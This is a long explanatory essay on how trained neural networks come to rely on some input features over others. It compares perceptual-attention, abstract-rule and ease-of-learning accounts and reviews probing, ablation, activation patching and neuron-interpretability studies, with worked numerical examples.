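# Do neural networks select features by perception-like attention or by abstract rules?

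## The question and the terms it needs

Feature selectivity is the tendency of a trained neural network to base its answers on some properties of its input and not others. A network that sorts animal photographs might depend on the texture of the fur, the outline of the body or the grass behind the animal, and its score on familiar photographs will not show which. Two explanations come from psychology. One is that selection resembles perceptual attention, the weighting of some parts or aspects of a stimulus over others, and that networks may even acquire it from human perception. The other is that selection follows abstract rules. A third explanation, which does not draw on psychology, is that networks use whatever is easiest to learn.

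Three objects are enough to show the difficulty. A learner sees a green diamond labeled "dax", then a purple circle and a purple diamond, both labeled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) used this layout in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, with made-up words so that the categories would be new to both people and machines.

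A learner could label the three training objects correctly by giving colour a large weight and shape none, by holding the rule "green things are daxes", or by storing the three objects and giving each new object the label of the one it most resembles. Training accuracy cannot distinguish these strategies. A green circle can distinguish the third from the other two. It shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so a learner that counts resemblances faces a tie, while the other two answer "dax", as people typically do. But the colour weighting and the colour rule agree on every green or purple object.

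Without the purple diamond, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, and the green circle becomes a cue conflict, a test in which two features that normally agree point to different answers. Dasgupta and colleagues call the learner's preference in this test its feature-level bias, and they link it to which feature the learner picks up more easily. They expect people to go by shape and say "fep", so adding the purple diamond to the training objects should be enough to move people from shape to colour.

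### Networks, features and selectivity

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors.

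Suppose the input codes green as 1 and purple as 0, circle as 1 and diamond as 0. A unit with weight 2 on colour, weight 0 on shape and a bias of −1 has activation 1 for anything green and 0 for anything purple. If the network answers "dax" whenever this unit is active, it gets all three training objects right. If the weight on shape is −2 instead, the unit is active only for the green diamond, so it has in effect memorised one example. The network still gets all three training objects right, but it labels the green circle "fep". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point to the cut-off at zero as a source of selectivity, because it lets a network respond strongly to some things and not at all to others.

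A feature is a property that one can compute from the input, such as an object's colour, its shape, or whether two objects match. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use the word differently. For Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a feature is a geometric structure in the space of a network's activations, such as a direction, that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word, among them single neurons and parts of circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some internal structures may represent properties of the output the network is about to produce, rather than properties of the input. Since the question here is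 what a network picks out of its input, it is clearer to keep "feature" for the property and to call the internal structure a representation of it.

Selectivity means one thing for a single unit and another for a whole network. A unit is selective for a feature if it is active when the feature is present and inactive, or nearly inactive, when it is absent. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with an internal representation in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at pictures of it. A representation of bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to these, so the researchers who found it had to check that its strongest activations came only when that particular bridge was present. Many neurons fail such a check because they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

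A whole network is selective for colour if its answers change when only an object's colour changes, but not when other features change. Its individual units may not share this selectivity. Some may respond to shape even though no answer depends on shape, and there may be no single unit that responds to colour alone. Researchers therefore use probes to read features from internal activity, and use ablation and activation patching to test whether that activity affects the output.

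### Two things called attention

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In perception, people can attend to a location, a feature or a whole dimension. In experiments on location, they keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue tells them where a pattern will appear, and they do worse when the cue is wrong. When they attend to a feature, such as one orientation, they detect faint gratings with that orientation better than others. Attending to a dimension is the closest case to the daxes and feps. An example is the Stroop test, in which colour names appear in coloured ink and people report either the word or the ink. They know in advance which dimension matters, but not which colour will appear.

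Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, require more than a weighting of features before they equate a network's mechanism with human attention. People can redirect their attention without training. For example, someone waiting for a hired car can learn its colour and immediately look for that colour. Human attention also works under processing limits, so attending more to one place means attending less to another. A network that has learned to weight colour from thousands of examples need not have either property.

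Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, contain an operation with the same name. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and a component called an attention head moves information between the positions in that sequence. From the numbers at each position, the head uses learned weights to compute three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each query with every key by a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the standard formula:

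$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(e)_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

For example, a head might compare the query (1, 1, 1, 1) with two items, a green diamond with the key (1, 1, 1, 1) and a purple circle with the key (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4 and 2. Since $d_k$ is 4, the head divides both by $\sqrt{4} = 2$, giving 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 10.11, gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the diamond's value is 1 and the circle's is 0, the head outputs 0.73. Without the division by 2, the weights would have been 0.88 and 0.12. Vaswani and colleagues added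 the division because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where it hardly reacts to small changes, which makes the gradients used in training very small.

The attention weights apply to positions, so this head takes 73 per cent of whatever the diamond's value vector contains, whether colour, shape or both. The vector's contents depend on other learned weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. A high attention weight on the diamond therefore does not prove that the network used its colour. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, also warn that attention weights do not reliably explain what a network does.

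*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) attributes the operation's name to the selective way it mixes information. Lindsay, however, finds less of biological attention in transformers than in the recurrent networks that came before them, because transformers have no obvious top-down signal from the task. The closest psychological parallel may be priming, in which one stimulus alters the processing of the next. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, call the term a misnomer. They argue that the operation groups similar patches of an image together, because a dot product measures similarity. When they showed image transformers a display with one odd item, the attention modules generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background,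 whereas human vision favors the odd item.

That is a fair objection to the name, though transformer attention may do more than grouping. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that early layers in many image transformers favour similar patches, but they note that dissimilar patches can supply useful context. *From generative AI to the brain* suggests that bottom-up attention, the automatic pull of a conspicuous item, could be seen as a more limited variant of the transformer operation. The name doesn't settle the question of feature selectivity, because attention heads are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to weight features as people do.

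### What counts as a rule

"Rule" is just as ambiguous. Dasgupta and colleagues use it to mean reliance on few features. A rule-based learner categorizes using the smallest set of features that supports the category boundary, while an exemplar-based learner uses overall similarity to remembered examples. They treat the difference as a matter of degree that they can measure. By this definition, the unit that responds to anything green already implements a rule.

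In a stricter sense, an abstract rule does not depend on particular items. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, asked whether a well-practised rule still applies equally easily to any relevant stimulus. They had 29 people sort striped discs, 8,400 times each, by whether the stripes had a shallow or a steep tilt; the width of the stripes was irrelevant. The participants then sorted discs with new tilts or new widths. The results supported a model in which an abstract rule controls the early responses, while long practice builds a faster, direct link from the familiar tilts to the response. In this model, an expert's responses to familiar discs still match the rule, but the rule no longer produces them.

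In the most demanding sense, an abstract rule is a condition for a response that holds whatever particular items fill its roles, or variables. For example, "the third item repeats the first" applies to items of any colour or shape, as long as the same item fills both places. A learner with this rule should cope with orange and turquoise objects the first time it encounters them, whereas the green-detecting unit cannot detect that two orange objects match.

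The expert sorters illustrate an older distinction between rules that fit behavior and rules that guide it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first grammar, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys because they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, because a rule that guides speech has to help cause it. Quine also held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it.

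Claims that networks follow rules usually take a middle position, that a rule can guide behaviour without anyone stating it. Quine attributed this position to the linguist Noam Chomsky and distrusted it, but did not rule it out. He asked what evidence could favour one unstated rule over another that yields the same sentences, and thought it would have to come from other dispositions, such as which inferences a speaker accepts. The usual view is that Chomsky answered him, though King disputes this in *Quine and Chomsky*. With networks, researchers can also get evidence by altering the internal activity that supposedly carries the rule and checking whether the answers change as the rule implies.

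Rules and attention can also work together. To apply the rule "shallow stripes go in category A", a person attends to tilt and ignores width. Kovacs and Ashby point out that people learn categories with a one-dimensional boundary much faster than the same categories rotated so that both dimensions matter. Pigeons and rats learn the two equally fast. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learn the one-dimensional categories faster, so the advantage probably doesn't require language and may come from an ability to attend to one dimension at a time. Evidence that a network weights a single dimension is therefore not evidence against its using a rule.

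### What "borrowed" can mean

The idea that networks get their selectivity from perception covers at least three different claims. One is that a network learns human preferences from material people produced. People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, and their labels and captions record what they noticed. A network could pick up those preferences without any mechanism that resembles human attention. If it did, training on material that people had not selected should weaken them.

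It may instead mean borrowing within the network, which need not involve anything human. The later layers, which settle the category, reuse what the earlier layers already extract, such as edges and colours. The weakest claim is only an analogy, in which a researcher takes a term from psychology because the behaviour looks similar. An analogy can be a good source of experiments, but it doesn't imply anything about where the selectivity came from.

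### Where the predictions differ

The table gives each view in a fairly pure form. For perceptual attention, it assumes the ambitious version, in which networks have human preferences and human flexibility. Someone who means only an analogy claims much less.

| Test | Perceptual attention | Abstract rules | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features predict the labels equally well, then conflict | The network follows the feature that people favour | No prediction about which feature wins; the answers follow one condition consistently | The network follows the feature it learns more readily, whatever people favour |
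| New objects with unfamiliar colours or shapes | Accuracy survives changes in the ignored dimension but may fall with new values on the weighted one | Accuracy holds for any objects that fill the roles | Accuracy holds only while the easy feature still goes with the label |
| A cue or instruction changes the task, without retraining | The weighting moves to the newly relevant feature | A different condition applies to the same objects | The easy feature keeps its hold |
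| Internal activity | Responses to the relevant feature grow relative to the rest | Some activity represents a role or relation, whatever objects fill it | The easier feature appears earlier in training or more strongly |

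## How probing and ablation show which features a network uses

Probing a network or measuring its single units shows what information its activity contains. To show that its answers depend on that information, researchers have to change the activity, by ablation or activation patching.

### Measuring a unit's selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a simple index from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, then compared the highest of these averages, $\mu_{max}$, with the unit's average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

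$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with an average activation of 3 for daxes and 1 for feps scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit equally active for all classes scores 0, and one active for only a single class scores 1.

A unit that is active for anything green can get the same score as one that is active only for the green diamond. On the three training objects, both are active for the dax and inactive for the feps, so both score 1. Both still score 1 when the green circle is added and the four objects are grouped by colour, even though the second unit is inactive for the green circle and so averages 0.5 for green objects and 0 for purple ones. When the objects are grouped by shape, the first unit scores 0, because it is active for one diamond and one circle, but the second still scores 1. A perfect score for colour therefore shows that a unit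 is active only for one colour, but not that the colour alone is enough to activate it.

The index can also miss information. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. The index can also miss features that several classes share. A unit that detects wheels might respond equally to cars, buses and bicycles, and so look unselective when the images are sorted by vehicle.

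### Probing many units at once

A linear probe works like one extra unit that takes a weighted sum of a whole layer's activations and classifies the input as green if the sum is above a threshold. Researchers train the probe while keeping the network's own weights fixed, then test it on new inputs. If the probe does well, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can distinguish green from purple, but this doesn't show whether the network itself uses such a sum.

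A probe's high accuracy may come largely from the probe's own learning. A layer can contain thousands of units, enough for even a simple classifier to memorise many labels. Researchers usually check for this with a control task. If the pictures show 200 different objects, for example, they label each object "dax" or "fep" by coin toss, keep that label in every picture, and train an identical probe on these labels. The labels are unrelated to any property of the objects, so the probe can learn them only by memorising each object's label. If accuracy is 97 per cent for colour but 55 per cent for the coin-toss labels, the layer's activity itself probably separates the colours. If accuracy on the coin-toss labels is 95 per cent, the colour result is only weak evidence of that.

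A control task does not show whether a feature was already readable before training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave networks a string of 32 zeros and ones, where one feature was simply the value of a particular input. A linear readout from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network recovered that value with at least 98 per cent accuracy, because random weights scramble the inputs without erasing them. The right comparison is therefore with an untrained copy of the network. Colour in a picture is also a simple feature, and it might survive the scrambling too.

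Even a feature that appears only in the trained network may be a by-product that doesn't affect its answers. To find out, researchers have to alter or remove the feature and see whether the answers change.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes part of a network's activity. Researchers hold a unit at 0 for every input (zero ablation) or at its average value (mean ablation). The choice matters because later layers have adapted to the unit's normal range. If the unit rarely takes the substitute value, accuracy can fall because later layers receive an unusual input, not because they have lost information.

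Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its mean activation was more disruptive than setting it to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so they used zero. The reason may be that a unit that is inactive for most images often takes the value 0 but almost never its own average. A result that appears under both kinds of ablation is more convincing than one that depends on which value is substituted.

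When a feature is spread over many units, researchers can remove the direction that a probe has found. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector $u$. If $h$ is the layer's activity for some input, the altered activity is

$$h' = h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

With $h = (2, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the removal subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product with $u$ is now 0, as it will be for every other input, so the probe can no longer distinguish green from purple. If the network can't either, it was probably using something along that direction. Removing random directions for comparison shows how much damage any removal of this size would do.

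If the network performs as well after colour is removed from its activity, the result is harder to interpret. The network may never have used colour, or it may have a second representation of colour elsewhere. Researchers can check for a remaining copy in the same layer by training a new probe on the altered activity. Removing single units raises the same problem. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that if several units represent the same property, removing any one of them has little effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the property doesn't matter.

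Activation patching replaces activity with a value from another input instead of a constant. Suppose a network calls a green circle "dax" and a purple circle "fep". The researcher runs the network on the green circle and records one unit's activity, then runs the network on the purple circle with that unit set to the recorded value. If the answer switches from "fep" to "dax", that unit's activity was enough to change the answer, at least for this pair.

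The two inputs must differ only in colour. If a green circle were paired with a purple diamond, the patch might transfer shape as well. The patch must also be small, because copying a whole layer in a simple layered network doesn't show where colour is represented. Every later layer would then receive exactly the same input as it would for the green circle. Researchers therefore patch single units, attention heads or directions. Causal mediation scores measure the size of these effects, and distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap.

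### The dispute over selective units

A highly selective unit, such as one that responds only to dogs, is not necessarily more important to a network than other units. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal harmed performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, which is close to zero. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, selective units mattered no more than others.

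Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a routine rescaling of activity during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. They suggested that highly selective units might be harmful and that studying them might be misleading.

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they also looked at each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

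Both results can be true because overall accuracy is averaged across 365 classes. A 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and small gains in unrelated classes can cancel some of that. When Zhou and colleagues removed other units from the same layer one at a time, more than half of the layer's units turned out to lower accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the class it affected most.

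Leavitt and Morcos then asked something that ablation cannot answer. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed such a unit in the first place. They built the selectivity index into training instead:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{mean selectivity}$$

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. Discouraging them raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a CIFAR-10 network, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity, even slightly, made networks perform significantly worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity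 had moved from single units to combinations of units, and found that most of it had disappeared.

So networks can classify well without class-selective units, but a network that has learned a unit that responds to beds may still depend on it. The accuracy lost on each class when a unit is removed is therefore better evidence of which features a particular network uses.

All three papers are mainly about selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not extend to features. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita as one hint that they don't. In that study, removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

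### What the 2026 work on neurons adds

The debate has since moved to language models, and to whether a unit has a single function that a person can describe. For several years, most researchers thought units usually did not. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a layer's activity into pieces that are easier to interpret.

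In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activity the other way. If so, a neuron that seemed to mix two categories is selective for one feature of shape.

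Cammarata describes a language neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no single property of the text covers all three. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts such extensions as part of a single function.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan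 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the model that produced the 1.7 per cent figure, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Some of that rise may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

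A neuron with a clear description might still do nothing important, so ablation matters here too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step of a related model. Its prediction loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions thus depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the ones that short descriptions capture best. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

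A network's strong activations can be a small share of the total and still be numerous. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. Listing the features behind an answer means accounting for all of these neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret.

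*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when its activations are sorted by input, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap tested such contributions by switching neurons off, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron like the "John" one is selective for something the model is about to write, not for a feature of the input.

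They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. This supports part of what Morcos and colleagues argued in 2018, that a single unit rarely has much effect on the output. But studying single units now looks far less misleading than it did then.

### Why easy features hide abstract ones

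Measures that cover a whole layer have a weakness of their own, which bears directly on the choice between rules and ease of learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features of its 32 binary inputs through two separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, $A$. The hard feature depended on four others:

$$f_{easy}=A,\qquad f_{hard}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

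The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are on. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 sum to 3, so the feature is 1. Flipping any one input changes the feature, and knowing only three of the inputs gives no information about it. The feature is a small example of an abstract condition because eight different input patterns satisfy it and no single input is on in all of them.

The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but by the end it reported both perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in the second-to-last layer each feature explained. They worked in the opposite direction from a probe. A probe predicts the feature from the activity, whereas they predicted the activity from the feature:

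$$R_f^2=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\lVert W_f^{*}f(I)-\phi(I)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi(I)\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here $\phi(I)$ is the layer's activity for input $I$ minus its average over all inputs, $W_f^{*}f(I)$ is the best linear prediction of that activity from the feature's value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test inputs. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the feature explains all the variation in the layer's activity.

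In a hypothetical layer with two units, the first is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The squared length of the activity is always 9 + 1 = 10. A prediction from the easy feature alone gets the first unit exactly right and misses the second by 1, so $R^2$ is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. For the hard feature, $R^2$ is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. Yet a probe could read either feature without error, and the network could use either equally well.

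*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in the real network, where the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. The easy feature's share kept growing after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The order of learning explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can compute "either but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the internal activity will differ. The researchers therefore predicted the activity from all the possible patterns of the four relevant inputs,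 which accounts for any of these methods. With the hard feature learned first, this removed the gap, and in some cases slightly reversed it in favor of the hard feature.

The same bias appeared in some other settings, but not all. Features present in only 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. Among image networks that learned to report colour, texture and shape, a plain design represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, in which shortcuts carry activity past some layers, represented shape most strongly, even though shape was the slowest to learn. When the networks had to report the properties of one object in a picture of three and whether the other two matched, both designs represented the simple properties more strongly than the matches, though this difference had mostly faded by the second-to-last layer.

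An analyst who starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, could easily overlook the hard feature. In the two-feature network, activity along the top two directions split cleanly by the easy feature and showed hardly a trace of the hard one. Comparing networks can also mislead in this way. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, while networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other.

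The hard feature was weakly represented but still strongly affected the network's answers. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the network's typical activity when the feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Doing this for the easy feature could flip every answer about it without changing any about the hard one. Doing it for the hard feature could flip every answer about that feature with a much smaller change, and answers about the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large.

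This limits one kind of evidence for the ease-of-learning view. If a network represents colour strongly and "these two match" weakly, colour may have been easier to learn, but the network may still depend on both. To show that the network ignores the match, a researcher needs to test it on inputs where the two cues favour different answers, or intervene on the weaker representation.

By 2025, Lampinen and colleagues thought that such analyses had some value. The easy features they find are real and affect the answers, and two networks that look alike because of an easy feature do share part of their computation. But the analyses may not give a complete account. Causal tests don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to ablate or patch. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the contribution of another, so that a network with two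 mechanisms seems to have one. Lampinen and colleagues propose starting from a full description of the behaviour, since answers that no known representation explains are a sign that something is missing.

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of how a system can follow an exact rule without leaving a readable trace of it. The technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate results look meaningless to anyone without the key. Such computation is usually too slow for practical use, so there is little reason to expect a trained network to work this way.

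### When a pattern predicts a rule but works against it

Observation and ablation can also support opposite conclusions. This happened in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training examples equally well. The counting rule requires a string to have as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The string "())(" passes only the counting rule, because its counts match but its third bracket has no opening bracket to close.

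The training data contained no strings of this last kind. Once all the networks had reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of string, Li and colleagues tested them on 1,000 strings that separated the two rules. Most networks followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small third group relied on whether the first bracket was an opening one, though this shortcut would have failed on half of the invalid training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from an early stage of training. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting.

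Li and colleagues next asked whether activity on familiar strings could predict the rule. In many networks with two or three layers, some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which the researchers call violations. There were two main types of these heads. A violation-detecting head always gave more weight to violations. A sign-matching head did so only if the last position was itself a violation, and otherwise favoured the other positions. In "())(", a violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket and a sign-matching head to the other three.

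Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. To test whether the heads carry out the rule, Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position, which destroys the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network in place. Networks with violation-detecting heads got worse at nesting, but networks with sign-matching heads got better, so the sign-matching heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. Ablating heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average, led to the same conclusion.

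The suppressing type was also far more common. Of the networks with heads that tracked violations on familiar strings, 81 per cent had sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had violation-detecting heads, and 8 per cent had both. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the new strings, so the labels are not entirely stable. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching pattern is either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that fails on unfamiliar strings. It can't just be a leftover from early training, because weight decay, a training penalty that tends to remove such leftovers, made it more common.

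In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which is the grammatical rule. Both rules worked in training because the first auxiliary was always the main clause's. Models with attention heads that concentrated on the main clause's verb tended to follow the grammatical rule on new sentences, but ablating those heads had almost no effect.

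Li and colleagues take this as a reason to value prediction for its own sake, because a pattern that reveals which rule a network will follow is useful even if it doesn't produce the rule. That is reasonable if the goal is to anticipate how a network will behave on new inputs, but prediction alone doesn't show what the network's selectivity consists of, since the same pattern can accompany a rule, carry it out or interfere with it.

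The choice of inputs matters for ablation too. On familiar bracket strings, forcing equal attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the accuracy a network lost there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on the strings that separate the rules. The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked on familiar strings and failed on new ones. An ablation that leaves ordinary accuracy intact is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part does nothing. Testing which rule a part supports requires inputs for which the rules give different answers.

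## The case that networks select features as perceptual attention does

The view that networks select features the way people attend to them began with models of how people learn categories. In these models, attention is a weight on each dimension of a stimulus, such as its colour or size, and learning a category partly means learning which dimensions to weight heavily. Proponents expect a trained network to weight its inputs similarly. Some build attention weights into the network, while others argue that training for accuracy is enough to produce the same behaviour.

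### A weight for each dimension

The generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986, treats every object a person remembers as a point in a space with one axis per dimension. To classify a new object $x$, the model computes its distance from each remembered object $y$ and converts that distance into a similarity:

$$d(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i-y_i|^{r}\Big)^{1/r},\qquad s(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

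A large attention weight $\alpha_i$ stretches dimension $i$, so that differences on it matter more, and a small one shrinks it. A weight of zero removes the dimension from the comparison. The constant $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $r$ sets how the differences combine. With $r = 1$ they add up, and with $r = 2$ they give a straight-line distance. The probability of choosing a category is that category's share of the total similarity.

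The daxes and feps show how this works. The learner remembers a green diamond as a dax and a purple circle and purple diamond as feps, and must label a green circle. If objects in the two colours differ by 1 on colour, objects in the two shapes differ by 1 on shape, and $r$ and $c$ are both 1, the model gives these results:

| Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Similarity to the dax | Total similarity to the feps | Chance of "dax" |
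|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.223 + 0.135 = 0.358 | 63% |

If the learner gives more weight to colour and less to shape, its more likely answer changes from "fep" to "dax", even though it remembers the same objects with the same labels. A learner that compares new objects with remembered ones can therefore behave much like one that follows a colour rule.

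Nosofsky's model does not explain how people find the right weights. Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turns it into a small network, also called ALCOVE, that learns them. The network has one input for each dimension, one hidden unit for each training object and one output for each category. It multiplies each input by an attention strength, and each hidden unit's activation is the similarity between the current object and the one the unit stores. After every guess, ALCOVE adjusts its attention strengths and the links from stored objects to categories in whatever direction reduces the error fastest.

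Four objects at the corners of a unit square show the effect. The two on the left belong to one category and the two on the right to another. When both weights are 1, each object is as far from the other member of its category as from its neighbour in the other category. If the horizontal weight rises to 2 and the vertical weight falls to 0, objects in the same category coincide and the two categories are 2 apart.

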